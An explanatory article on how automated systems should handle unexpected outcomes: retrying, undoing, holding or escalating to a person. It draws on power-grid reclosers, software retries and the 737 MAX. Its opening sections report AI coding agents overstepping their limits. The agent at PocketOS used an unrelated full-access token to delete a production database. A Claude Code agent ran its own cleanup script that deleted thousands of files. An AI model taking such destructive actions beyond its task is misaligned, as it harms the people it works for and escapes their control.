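# When automated systems should reassess risk after unexpected outcomes

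## What can an automated system do after an unexpected result?

An automated system acts on a prediction. A program restarts a crashed server because its designers expect the server to come back, and an autopilot moves a control surface because the aircraft should then turn. An unexpected outcome is any result the plan did not predict: an error, no effect, or a different kind of effect. The system can then continue towards the original goal, or it can treat the failure as a sign that it has misjudged the situation and stop until someone has reassessed the risk. Power companies, aircraft makers and nuclear regulators worked out answers to this problem decades ago. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, raise it again because they can produce corrections that no designer foresaw.

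One such correction deleted a small American company's database in April 2026. The company and its supplier both published accounts of what happened, so the case is unusually easy to examine.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. A coding agent (Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system, separate from the one customers use, where developers test changes. The agent met a credential mismatch, meaning that a key or password was not the one the service required. It then sent a delete command to Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command removed a storage volume holding the production database, the live records that paying customers depended on, and the volume's backups disappeared from view with it. The AI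 Incident Database's *Incident 1469* dates the event to 24 April 2026.

The injured party and its supplier, Railway, agree on the main facts. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, reproduces the command and confirms that the agent found an access token on the user's machine, that the token carried the widest access Railway grants, and that Railway's programming interface (API) carried out deletions immediately and irreversibly. These admissions reflect badly on Railway, which makes them easier to believe.

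Other details come only from the founder, Jer Crane. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on the social network X, he wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent was running under written rules against destructive commands. He also wrote that the token came from a file unrelated to the task, and that he had created the token only to add and remove web domains. His post quotes the delete command but includes no log of the session. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither of the agent's makers, Cursor and Anthropic, appeared to have made any statement.

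After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had acted and published its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This reply is not evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked for its reasons generates a plausible account from the conversation so far, including any accusation in it, and that account may not match the computation behind the earlier command. Railway's account supports the reply's statement that nobody had asked for a deletion, but there is no such support for the statement about guessing. Crane and Abdelwahab both say the agent decided that deletion would help, but they are also inferring a motive from an action.

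Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS got back. Crane's first post, written about thirty hours after the deletion, described a restore from a three-month-old backup. That Saturday, customers were arriving at rental firms that had no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reported persisting gaps on that basis, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the most recent months. Later accounts supersede both reports. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News on 29 April that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said Railway had restored the data, within 30 minutes of the two men making contact. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data again. The claim that the recovery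 was complete relies on statements from the companies involved.

According to Abdelwahab, the confusion arose because Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and the delete command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. So for about two days, Crane was himself mistaken about what had survived.

### Basic terms

Every automated system works from a recorded state, which is the information it holds about itself and its surroundings. This record can differ from the actual state. At PocketOS, the task concerned the staging environment, but the volume served production. Neither company has mentioned any check during the session that could have exposed the difference.

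A corrective action is anything a system does in response to an unexpected outcome, whether to reach the original goal or to limit damage. The term covers bad corrections as well as good ones, and it includes the deletion.

A safe state is one in which the system can wait without the danger growing. The agent was already in a safe state when it encountered the credential error, because a staging environment can stay broken overnight without affecting car-rental customers. An aircraft with a failed engine has no comparable state, so requiring every system to stop after a failure would be a poor rule.

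Before acting again, a system (or the person responsible for it) can reassess the risk by judging what the next action could do, given the state observed after the failure. For the PocketOS agent, this required finding out which databases relied on the volume and whether Railway could restore a deleted volume. Railway had already answered the recovery question on its support forum. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April asked whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions from the web dashboard. Eleven days later, a risk assessment for PocketOS's volume should have been based on that answer. Railway did eventually recover the data, but nothing in the documentation gave grounds for expecting it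 to.

An automated system can ask a person to approve a particular action before taking it. It can also escalate, which is broader because the system hands the person the decision itself, along with the evidence collected so far. For example, after a credential fails, an agent seeking approval might ask "may I delete this volume?", and a hurried developer may well say yes. If the agent escalated instead, it would report that the credential failed, list what it has checked, and leave open what to do about it.

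### The options and what they assume

After a failure, a system has five broad options. Each relies on an assumption about the actual state that the system may be unable to verify.

| Option | What the system does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Repeats the same action unchanged | The fault will clear by itself, and a second attempt does no harm if the first partly worked |
| Undo (rollback) | Reverses a completed action to return to an earlier state | The earlier state is still reachable, and nothing since then depends on the change |
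| Try something else | Takes a different action towards the same goal | The diagnosis is right, and the system can predict the effects of a step outside the plan |
| Hold | Stops and waits | The system is in a safe state or can reach one |
| Hand over | Escalates to a person | Someone can respond in time, and knows or can discover what the system does not |

A retry makes sense after a transient fault, which clears by itself, as when a network connection drops for a second. A persistent fault remains until something outside the failed action changes, so retrying alone doesn't help. A wrong credential is normally a persistent fault. Sending it again at PocketOS would have achieved nothing, though it would probably have done no damage either.

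Whether a system can undo an action depends on the interface it used as well as on the action itself. Until late April 2026, Railway gave users 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion made from its dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that API deletions now have the same delay. Before this change, an agent that had learned from the dashboard that deletions were reversible would have been wrong to assume the same of its own API command.

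Trying something else depends most heavily on the recorded state, because the system must predict the effects of a step that nobody planned. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes another such case, though its only source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a mirror (a duplicate copy) of a project. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own cleanup script, which protected linked folders at one level but not the folders nested beneath them. The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, and an older copy replaced 7,332 of them. The losses extended to the project's version history, so the developer could not restore the rest from there. The agent then left a message telling the developer to stop and read what had gone wrong, but it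 needed to escalate earlier, when it was deciding whether to use its own script.

Holding and handing over usually belong together, because a person called in to help has very little time to act if the danger keeps growing. If the system holds without telling anyone, the fault may go unfixed and the work unfinished.

### Three general answers

Engineers have not agreed on a single rule for choosing among these options. They have developed three general approaches because their fields differ in how often faults occur, what a wrong correction can destroy and how long a system can wait.

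One option is to keep correcting the problem automatically. In computing, this is called self-healing software. A large online service runs on so many machines that some are always failing, and no staff could approve every restart. Supervising programs therefore compare the number of working copies of a service with the number that should exist, and start new copies until the two match. Fault-tolerant control applies a similar idea to moving machines. When a motor or control surface fails, the controller shifts the load to those that still work, often within a fraction of a second, because the vehicle could become unstable while a person decided what to do. Automatic correction is a good choice where faults are common and delay is harmful.

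Automatic correction relies on designers choosing and testing the corrections beforehand. An ordinary supervising program can restart a service a thousand times without deleting its database, because it has no way to delete it. An AI agent instructed to continue until the task succeeds is just as persistent, but it can try any correction its access allows.

A system can also correct itself within a pre-authorised limit, meaning that people decide in advance which corrections it may make without asking, and how often. For example, after a fault disconnects a power line, grid protection equipment may reconnect it automatically a fixed number of times and must then leave it disconnected. Engineers have already assessed the risk for that class of faults, so the equipment can act fast without judging each case. Using up the permitted attempts also suggests that the fault is persistent. One objection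 is that a limit covers only the situations people imagined when they set it.

A limit must also be enforced, and PocketOS's was not. According to Crane, the prohibition on destructive commands was part of the model's written instructions, which he called advisory, and the token permitted far more than those instructions did. He also complained that every Railway token gave full control. Abdelwahab disputes this. He says Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. Both have a point. A token limited to staging should have blocked the deletion of a production volume. But the stored tokens on Abdelwahab's list restrict where a token can act, not which operations it can perform. The list includes no token that can only change domains, which is the kind Crane believed he had.

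The strictest option is to stop until a person authorises the next step. Nuclear operators do this before restarting a reactor after certain serious events, and machine-safety rules require a deliberate restart after an emergency stop. The reasoning is that whoever approved the original action relied on an understanding of the situation that the failure has put in doubt, so that approval should not extend to a new action. Stopping suits settings where a wrong restart could kill someone and staying stopped is comparatively safe. As a further reason to apply the rule to AI agents, Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going, but he gives no figures for either tendency.

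Crane wants this treatment for destructive operations only. He proposes a confirmation that an agent cannot complete for itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a message sent through a separate channel. Railway's own assistant similarly holds destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect. In May 2026, a customer complained in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that this assistant had suspected corruption in a crashed database, erased the volume and created an empty one. Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed both changes marked as discarded, so neither had taken effect. If the bot read the screenshots correctly, the assistant proposed a fix as drastic as the one at PocketOS, and the review step prevented it from erasing the data.

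Asking a person for approval takes their attention every time. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* cites a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders by Rubrik, an AI security company, in which roughly 86 per cent said that agents needed more manual oversight than they saved in efficiency. Rubrik has a commercial interest in worries about agents, and the survey collected opinions rather than measuring hours worked. Still, a developer who must approve every retry of a dropped connection is doing much of the work the agent was meant to take over.

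## How much does a failure change what the system knows?

How much a failure should lower confidence in the recorded state depends on what could have caused the failure. In simple cases, an engineer can calculate how much to lower it. A dropped connection provides almost no information about the database behind it, but other failures provide a lot. For example, when a command that normally works fails twice in a row, the most likely explanation may be that the recorded state was already wrong.

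### How the recorded and actual states come apart

An action can fail after doing only part of its work. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) simulated six online services, including billing, email and a database, and made agents' requests fail in several ways. In one test, an agent sends a batch of database rows and the service stores the first half, but the agent receives only a timeout, meaning no reply came in the time allowed. It would be wrong to record the batch as either failed or complete. The agent should read the table and insert only the missing rows.

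When an acknowledgement is lost, the action succeeds but the agent never receives confirmation. It gets the same timeout as it would if the action had never run, so a retry can repeat the action. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, included five workflows with nothing to block duplicates. In all 400 trials of those workflows, naive retries after a lost acknowledgement repeated the action.

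A system can usually find out whether an action that seemed to fail took effect by checking before it retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that checking the external state first reduced duplicates in every setting tested. In Li's simulation, leading models instructed to act exactly once created duplicates in only 0.5% of episodes with a lost acknowledgement, because they checked whether the first attempt had worked. But the same models created duplicates in 56% of episodes where the original request was still in progress. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original also went through.

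A "not found" result is weaker evidence that an action failed than it seems. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) lists three situations that can produce it: the action failed permanently, it is still running, or it finished but the lookup does not show it yet. Retrying without protection against duplicates is correct in the first situation but does the work twice in the other two.

Li proves that checking cannot completely remove this uncertainty. Suppose a request times out, and it will either never run or run late. An agent that relies only on its observations, and that always finishes the job when the request never runs, must resend the request by some deadline. If a late request is delayed by more than that deadline plus any lag in the lookup, the agent will have seen the same things in both cases when it resends, so it will create a duplicate when the original runs late. The proof does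 not apply if the service guarantees a maximum delay, because the agent can wait that long and then check, but few services publish such a guarantee.

A system that blocks duplicate actions may still not know whether the first attempt worked. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) reports a comparison using 100 trials with lost or delayed replies. A set-up that suppressed duplicates repeated no action but left the outcome unresolved in every trial. A set-up that also reconciled its record with the target system resolved every outcome.

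With a faulty sensor, the system receives a reply, but the reply is false. If a level gauge sticks at half full, the system can mistake a full tank for a failed pump, and the obvious correction, more pumping, makes the tank overflow. The recorded level may have been wrong before the system started pumping.

Failed actions also have side effects. A robot arm that drops a part also leaves an obstacle on the floor. In software, the side effect is often a later step that relied on the failed one. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls a step contaminated if it took effect but depends on something that did not survive. An email confirming a booking that later fell through would be an example. Retrying the booking does not correct the email, which may now have the wrong date.

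Finally, the cause of the failure may still be there when the system acts again. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon Web Services' automation disrupted DynamoDB, its database service. Programs called Enactors write the network addresses that other software uses to find DynamoDB. According to AWS, one Enactor ran unusually late and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. It had checked at the start that its plan was the newer one, but the check was out of date by the time it wrote. InfoQ (2025) quotes AWS as saying that it had disabled the automation worldwide and would fix the fault before switching it back on. Correcting the addresses repaired the damage, but the same timing problem could have spoiled a later update.

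### Execution monitoring in early robots

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute were working on this problem around 1970, with a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. A program called STRIPS planned the robot's actions. It recorded the state of the robot's surroundings as a list of logical statements about rooms, doors and boxes. Each action had preconditions, statements that had to be true before the robot could carry it out.

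A second program, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it acted. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) wrote in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* that PLANEX had to determine at every step whether the plan had produced the expected results so far, which part still had to run, and whether that part could run in the current state of the world.

PLANEX kept a set of statements, called a kernel, for each point in the plan. A kernel lists the conditions that the remaining steps need but don't produce themselves. If the only remaining step is to push a box through a doorway, the kernel requires the robot and the box to be in the same room, and the door to connect that room with the target room. PLANEX tested the kernels from the end of the plan backwards. If the goal already held, it stopped. Otherwise it found the latest kernel that was true and carried out the step that followed. If no kernel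 was true, it called STRIPS to make a new plan. So PLANEX repeated a failed step only when the step's preconditions still held.

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) works through an anticipated scenario, rather than a real run, with an earlier version of the system. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its model contains three mistakes: it has box 1 in the wrong place (box 1 is already next to box 2), it omits box 5, and it lists a closed door as open.

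The robot sets off for box 1 and bumps into box 5. It backs away, photographs the obstacle and adds it to the model. The preconditions for going to box 1 still hold, so PLANEX repeats the step with a route that avoids the obstacle. The robot reaches the recorded position of box 1 and finds no box, so it takes another picture and corrects the model. The corrected model shows that boxes 1 and 2 are already together, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together. The robot then finds the door closed. No kernel is true any more, so STRIPS plans a new route through a third room.

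Only the closed door invalidated the rest of the robot's plan, although bumping into box 5 might seem a worse failure. After the bump, the robot updated its model before PLANEX chose the next step. Repeating the step with the old model would have sent the robot back into the box.

This order matters because PLANEX tested its kernels against the model and had no direct access to the room. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, which describes work at the same institute, distinguishes between the external world and the robot's internal model of it. Making the model match the world was harder than checking a plan. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a later system that assumed new information would arrive in logical form, so it did not have to extract facts from sensor signals.

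Fikes and colleagues considered making a completely new plan after every step but rejected the idea because it would take too much computation. They described their own procedure as rather optimistic. If a failure doesn't change the model, the preconditions still appear to hold, so PLANEX sends the robot to do the same thing again, and the published procedure sets no limit on the number of attempts. A system needs probabilities to learn from repeated failures, because a precondition that can only be true or false in the model is no less true after the tenth failure than after the first.

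### A valve that still reads open

This example and its numbers are invented. A control program tells a valve to close, but the valve's position sensor still reads open. This can happen for three reasons. The network loses 1% of commands. For 0.3% of commands, the sensor is stuck, so it reads open even though the valve has closed. For 0.2% of commands, the valve is jammed open.

Suppose that out of a million such commands, the network loses 10,000, the sensor is stuck in 3,000 cases and the valve is jammed in 2,000. The program cannot distinguish between these 15,000 failures. Two-thirds are lost commands, so after one failure a lost command is the most likely cause and a retry is sensible.

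Suppose the program retries every time, and the network again loses 1% of commands. Of the 10,000 cases that began with a lost command, 9,900 now end with a closed valve and a correct reading, and 100 fail again. All 5,000 cases with a stuck sensor or jammed valve also fail again, because those faults do not clear by themselves. After a failed retry, then, only 100 of the 5,100 remaining cases involve lost commands.

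| Cause | Chance per command | After one failure | After a failed retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network lost the command | 1% | 66.7% | 2% |
| Sensor stuck at "open" | 0.3% | 20% | 59% |
| Valve jammed | 0.2% | 13.3% | 39% |

The program's record shows a sound valve and a working sensor. That record is still correct if a command was lost, but it is wrong if the sensor is stuck or the valve is jammed. The chance that it is wrong is 0.5% before the first command, 33.3% after one failure, and 98% after two.

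After the second failure, the program should stop treating the network as a likely cause, but either the sensor or the valve could still be at fault. If the sensor has stuck, the valve is closed and is best left alone, but if the valve has jammed, fluid is still flowing and somebody must shut it off elsewhere. More retries cannot distinguish these faults, because both produce the same reading every time, but a different instrument, such as a flow meter, could. If the meter is right 95% of the time and shows no flow, the chance of a stuck sensor rises from 59% to 96%.

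### When a review is worth its cost

Probabilities alone don't settle whether to call a person. That also depends on what the system intends to do next, and a simple rule brings the two together. Review the next action when

p × L × q > C

Here p is the chance that the recorded state is wrong, L is the harm of acting on it if it is wrong, q is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer would stop, and C is the cost of the review, including the delay. The left side is the expected harm that a review would prevent. L and C must be in the same unit, such as thousands of dollars.

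Suppose the program could drive the valve's motor at full force. That might snap the stem of a jammed valve or damage one that is already shut, so L is 100. Assume reviewers stop 80% of harmful actions and a review costs 30. These figures are also invented. The table compares this forceful correction with resending the ordinary command, which can do little damage and has an L of 5.

| Next action | Failures so far | p × L × q | Review (C = 30)? | Chance that a retry works |
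|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full force | 1 | 26.7 | No | n/a |
| Full force | 2 | 78.4 | Yes | n/a |
| Ordinary retry | 1 | 1.3 | No | 66% |
| Ordinary retry | 2 | 3.9 | No | 2% |

The second failure reverses the answer for full force. The retry never needs a review, because the left side would be only 4 even if the record were certainly wrong. But a third attempt has about a 2% chance of working, so the program should stop retrying anyway. A limit on retries is useful even where retries are harmless, because it makes the system move on to something more informative.

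With these values of q and C, a second failure changes whether a review is worthwhile only for actions with an L between about 38 and 112. Between about 112 and 7,500, one failure is enough to justify a review. Above 7,500, a review is worthwhile before anything has failed, because even a 0.5% chance of a wrong record is too high. Deleting customers' only copy of their data probably falls in this last range, so the PocketOS agent's command should have been reviewed even if no credential had just failed.

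L is hard to set in practice, but some features of an action raise it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that monitoring should be strongest where stakes are high, where actions are irreversible (as with money transfers and deleted records), and where an agent can freely choose and combine tools. High stakes and irreversibility directly raise L. Freedom with tools probably affects p as well, since nobody has tested every combination. The paper also warns that monitoring is expensive and that badly calibrated alerts can overwhelm recipients, which raises C and probably lowers q.

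The rule depends on accurate probabilities, and in the valve example a small error can change the decision. Reviewing the forceful correction becomes worthwhile once p exceeds 37.5%, and after one failure p is 33.3%. If the network actually loses 0.8% of commands rather than 1%, p is 38.5% and the program should call someone after the first failure. Few operators could tell those two loss rates apart without a long record of failures.

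The example also assumes that commands are lost independently, which is false on a congested network. If 90% of lost commands are followed by another loss, a failed retry is poor evidence about the valve. It raises p only from 33.3% to 35.7%, which doesn't change the answer.

Causes that nobody listed are a more serious problem. Suppose that in one case in a thousand an installer has swapped the labels on two valves, so that each command closes the wrong one. Swapped labels would account for about 6% of first failures and 16% of cases where the retry fails too. A program that doesn't list this cause divides all the probability among the causes it does list, so it will be too confident in each of them. A missing cause becomes more likely after repeated failures, because the program has ruled out the usual transient fault.

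The rule also treats q as a fixed number, but q depends on how well reviewers perform when tested and on whether they have independent evidence. A reviewer who sees only the stuck sensor's reading will make the same mistake as the program. The rule ignores reviewers who block a correction that would have worked. It treats C as fixed too, though in some emergencies the harm from waiting grows by the second. And it compares a review only with going ahead, when checking the flow meter might be better than either.

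### Does an accurate record of the failure help?

Everything so far assumes that a system keeps an accurate record of what has failed. For an AI agent, much of that record is a text history of its actions and the replies it received. The software around the agent often edits this history to shorten it, repair it after an error or hand the task to another model. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the history doesn't match the actual state.

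One of their experiments used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. The researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They independently varied whether the change was really in the database and whether the reply in the agent's history reported success or failure. A model then took over and tried to finish the task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 made 1,040 attempts in total, across 65 groups of tasks.

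| | Reply reported success | Reply reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 28% of tasks completed | 45% |
| Change present in the database | 49% | 38% |

A success message helped when it was true and did considerable harm when it was false, a pattern that was clear in six of the eight models tested. The models still repeated the request in 53% of attempts after a false report of success, compared with 10% after a true one, so they were often discovering the problem for themselves.

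False reports of failure also caused damage. In tasks where the original change had added a database record, Claude Sonnet 5 added an exact duplicate in 51% of attempts after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference. Some of the effect may come from the wording, because the failure message stated outright that no data had changed, while the success message was an ordinary confirmation.

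Another experiment, on a test called AgentCE-Bench, was about mistakes rather than missing changes. In the test, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the correct entry for each square. Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 half-finished grids in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They left the wrong value in place, changed only the history, and measured how many of the next two or three unfinished squares the new model got right.

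The models got 66% right when they had a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, against 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value in the first place, the score fell to 44%, against 50% with the original history, which showed the error. The models probably used the history as a list of finished work and did not return to a square marked as done. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of the loss fell on other squares, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

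The two edits differed in source as well as truth. The note appeared as a message from the user and the false entry as the agent's own action, and models may pay more attention to a user. The researchers also created these mismatches deliberately, so the results do not show how often edited histories mislead agents in practice. Mismatches also arise without editing. In the original AgentCE-Bench runs, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the grid held a wrong value that was confirmed as set in the agent's own history.

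In a further test, warning these models that the record was wrong did not detectably help unless they were also given the correct value. A note that identified the wrong action and the wrong value, but gave no replacement, raised the score by 1.6 points over an uninformative note, too little to distinguish from no effect. A note with only the correct value raised it by 11.7 points over the original history.

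## When is it safe to retry automatically?

Retrying automatically makes most sense where faults usually clear by themselves and waiting for a person does harm. Overhead power lines are one example, and power companies automated their reconnection long before they had computers. Lightning, a falling branch or an animal can cause a short circuit that is over within a second, and engineers commonly estimate that such transient faults make up 70% to 80% of the total, or more. If a person had to approve every reconnection, one lightning strike could leave a town without power until a crew inspected the line.

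### Reclosers on power lines

An automatic recloser is a circuit breaker that can switch itself back on. It works in five steps:

1. It detects an abnormally high current and opens (trips), which cuts off the line beyond it.
2. It waits while the electric arc at the fault dies out and the air stops conducting. The first wait is typically under five seconds, and later ones last 10 to 30 seconds.
3. It closes again. If the current is normal, the fault was transient and the power stays on.
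4. If the high current returns, it trips again and repeats the cycle.
5. After a fixed number of trips it locks out, meaning that it stays open until someone resets it.

*Discovering and Diagnosing Protection Anomalies on Distribution Systems* (Wischkaemper, Benner and colleagues, 2023) describes a common setting with four trips, and therefore three retries. The first two trips are fast and the last two are slower. A fast trip can cut the current before it melts the fuse on a side branch, which saves the fuse if the fault is transient. If the fault remains after the second reclose, the slower trip gives the fuse time to melt and disconnect the branch, so the recloser can restore power to everyone else.

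Some studies found that three recloses clear as many as 90% of faults. Wischkaemper and colleagues at Texas A&M University warn that the newest of these studies is decades old, and one they cite dates from 1929. They plan to check the figure against more than 50,000 fault sequences in their own recordings. Until then, 90% is best treated as an upper estimate.

Reclosing onto a persistent fault sends another surge of current through the equipment. Atienza and Kelley (2018) point out in *Evaluating Overhead Line Reclosing Sequences Based on Transformer Through-Fault Exposure* that these surges can damage the upstream transformer's windings. They compare reclosing sequences by how much of this damage each one causes.

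Lockout limits the damage, but it can fail. Wischkaemper and colleagues documented twelve cases, at six companies, in which a recloser kept retrying dozens or hundreds of times. One recloser operated 740 times in one incident and, six months later, about 320 times in a 22-minute incident. In most cases the company did not know it had happened. The researchers suspect a broken lockout mechanism in old hydraulic reclosers, which generally cannot report what they are doing. The companies had set a limit on retries but had no routine way to find out that it had stopped working.

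Permission to retry can also expire. Some schemes on high-voltage transmission lines reclose only when grid conditions are acceptable. They can either give up after a set time or wait indefinitely, but NERC (2009), which oversees the reliability of North America's grid, warns that waiting indefinitely may lead to unpredictable and unwanted reclosing. A longer wait gives the grid more time to change after the first trip.

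### Why utilities stop reclosing in fire weather

Suppose four in five faults are transient. A reclose then succeeds four times for every time it fails, so it is worthwhile if the harm from a failure is less than four times the benefit of a success. A failed reclose on a wet day mainly wears out equipment and makes the lights flicker again, but on a hot, windy day the surge of current can throw sparks into dry grass.

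As an invented example, suppose a successful reclose saves $2,000, and a failed one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a $100 million fire. The expected cost of a failure is $100,000, or 50 times the saving. The reclose is as likely to succeed as it was on the wet day, but it is no longer worth attempting. In practice, the mix of faults may also change, since strong wind brings down more branches and wires, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

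After the Black Saturday bushfires of 2009, a royal commission in the Australian state of Victoria called for restrictions on reclosing when fire danger is high. Wischkaemper and colleagues describe power companies taking a similar precaution during hot, dry and windy periods. The companies turn on sensitive trip settings that cut the power without deliberate delay and block reclosing. Some companies credit these settings with reducing the number of fires that power lines start, though the paper gives no figures.

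Customers also lose power for longer when the sensitive settings prevent a retry. A company may require a crew to patrol the whole dead section before restoring power, which can take hours. In one case, a failing cable fitting produced 79 brief pulses of current over six and a half months, and every pulse cleared by itself. Three occurred while the sensitive settings were on, and each time a recloser cut off 1,900 customers. One of those three pulses had ended about a thirtieth of a second before the recloser opened, so the patrol had nothing to find. On an ordinary day, the power would have stayed on or come back within seconds. The companies accept outages like these to lower the risk of fire.

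### What makes a software retry safe

Many software faults are transient too. *Why Retries Are More Dangerous Than Failures* (Jonathan, 2026), an opinion article for programmers, recommends several protections against retries that make a failure worse. The ones described here are standard industry practice.

Automatic retries are safest when the request is idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. "Set the thermostat to 20 degrees" is idempotent, but "raise the temperature by two degrees" is not. Charging a customer's card is not idempotent either, but a programmer can give each payment a unique key and send the same key with every retry. If the payment service has already processed that key, it returns the earlier result instead of charging the card again.

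The delay between attempts should also grow, for example from one second to two, four and then eight. This practice, called backoff, gives an overloaded server time to recover. But if thousands of programs lose their connections at once, identical delays will make them all retry at once, so programmers add a random amount to each delay.

Finally, automatic retries need a maximum number of attempts, and that limit must account for other programs that also retry, because their attempts multiply. Suppose a website calls a booking service, which calls a payment service, which calls a database. If each of the three callers makes up to three attempts, a single click can produce 27 requests to the database. One solution is to let only one of the three callers retry.

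A software circuit breaker counts recent failures across many requests and, if there are too many failures, stops sending requests. After a pause, it lets a trial request through, much as a recloser tests a power line.

### How retries can keep an outage going

A metastable failure is one that continues after its original cause has gone, often because of retries. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls retries an excellent defence against transient failures, but describes how, on rare occasions, the extra work they create stops a server from replying in time, which leads to more retries.

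In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues studied how often this happens. Their presentation of the work gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task temporarily reduces its capacity to 600. Requests queue up, replies arrive too late, and clients resend their requests, which raises the load to 1,400. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the service stays overloaded because it is still receiving 400 requests a second more than it can handle.

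In this example, a single retry per request doubles the load, so limiting each client to one retry would not end the outage. The service would recover if all the clients together sent fewer than 300 retries a second, because the total would then be below 1,000. A safe limit therefore has to cover the combined retries of all clients, and it depends on the service's spare capacity.

Spare capacity is expensive, so operators often run with little of it. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the operator can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times the traffic it can handle.

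A search of hundreds of public incident reports found 21 failures that appeared to be metastable, though some reports lacked the detail to be sure. Retries sustained 11 of them. At Amazon Web Services, metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade. To recover, engineers often had to shed load, or deliberately turn requests away. One outage at IBM lasted more than three days.

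The researchers selected these failures because they were metastable, so the figures don't show that retries usually do harm. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, reports that the usual protective mechanisms prevent or reduce the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. Retries probably prevent many small failures, which never appear in incident reports, and occasionally prolong a large one.

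Engineers can't yet reliably rule out such failures in advance. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) described protection against unknown metastable failures as an open problem. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) proposes a way to prove that a system will avoid them even if it contains the underlying fault. It traces the failures to poor scheduling, where the system does work in an order that favours the fault over the processes that would stabilise it. A server that always takes the oldest request first could be an example, because during an overload it may spend its time on requests whose senders have already given up.

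### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could repeat a wrong correction without limit. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When this angle passed a threshold in manual flight, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots then had to pull harder on the control column to raise the nose further, a handling characteristic that safety regulations require.

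The US aviation regulator's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) explains that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down when it should have done nothing. The pilots could counter this with electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabilizer. But when they released the switches, the software reset, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. This could repeat for as long as the false reading lasted.

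Each command moved the stabilizer a set amount from its current position, so several commands could add up to more than the pilots could overcome by pulling on the column. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement sensor that had come out of an earlier repair miscalibrated, and nobody had noticed.

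When pilots repeatedly trim the nose up after an automatic nose-down command, the command was most likely wrong. Those corrections were the best evidence available to MCAS, but its reset rule didn't treat them as a sign of error. It used the end of the pilots' correction as the signal to start again.

The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had faced similar sensor and stabilizer problems but landed safely after using cut-out switches to disable the stabilizer's motor. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the failure using existing procedures, and in November 2018 it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure as an interim measure. The Ethiopian crash came four months later. In its 2020 review, the FAA required a design in which safe flight would not depend on how quickly pilots carried out a procedure.

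Boeing's redesign allows MCAS to activate once each time the angle of attack gets too high. It can activate again only after the angle has fallen well below the threshold. If the pilots use the trim switches during an activation, MCAS pauses, and afterwards it can apply only what remains of the original command. The software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that pilots can always control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone.

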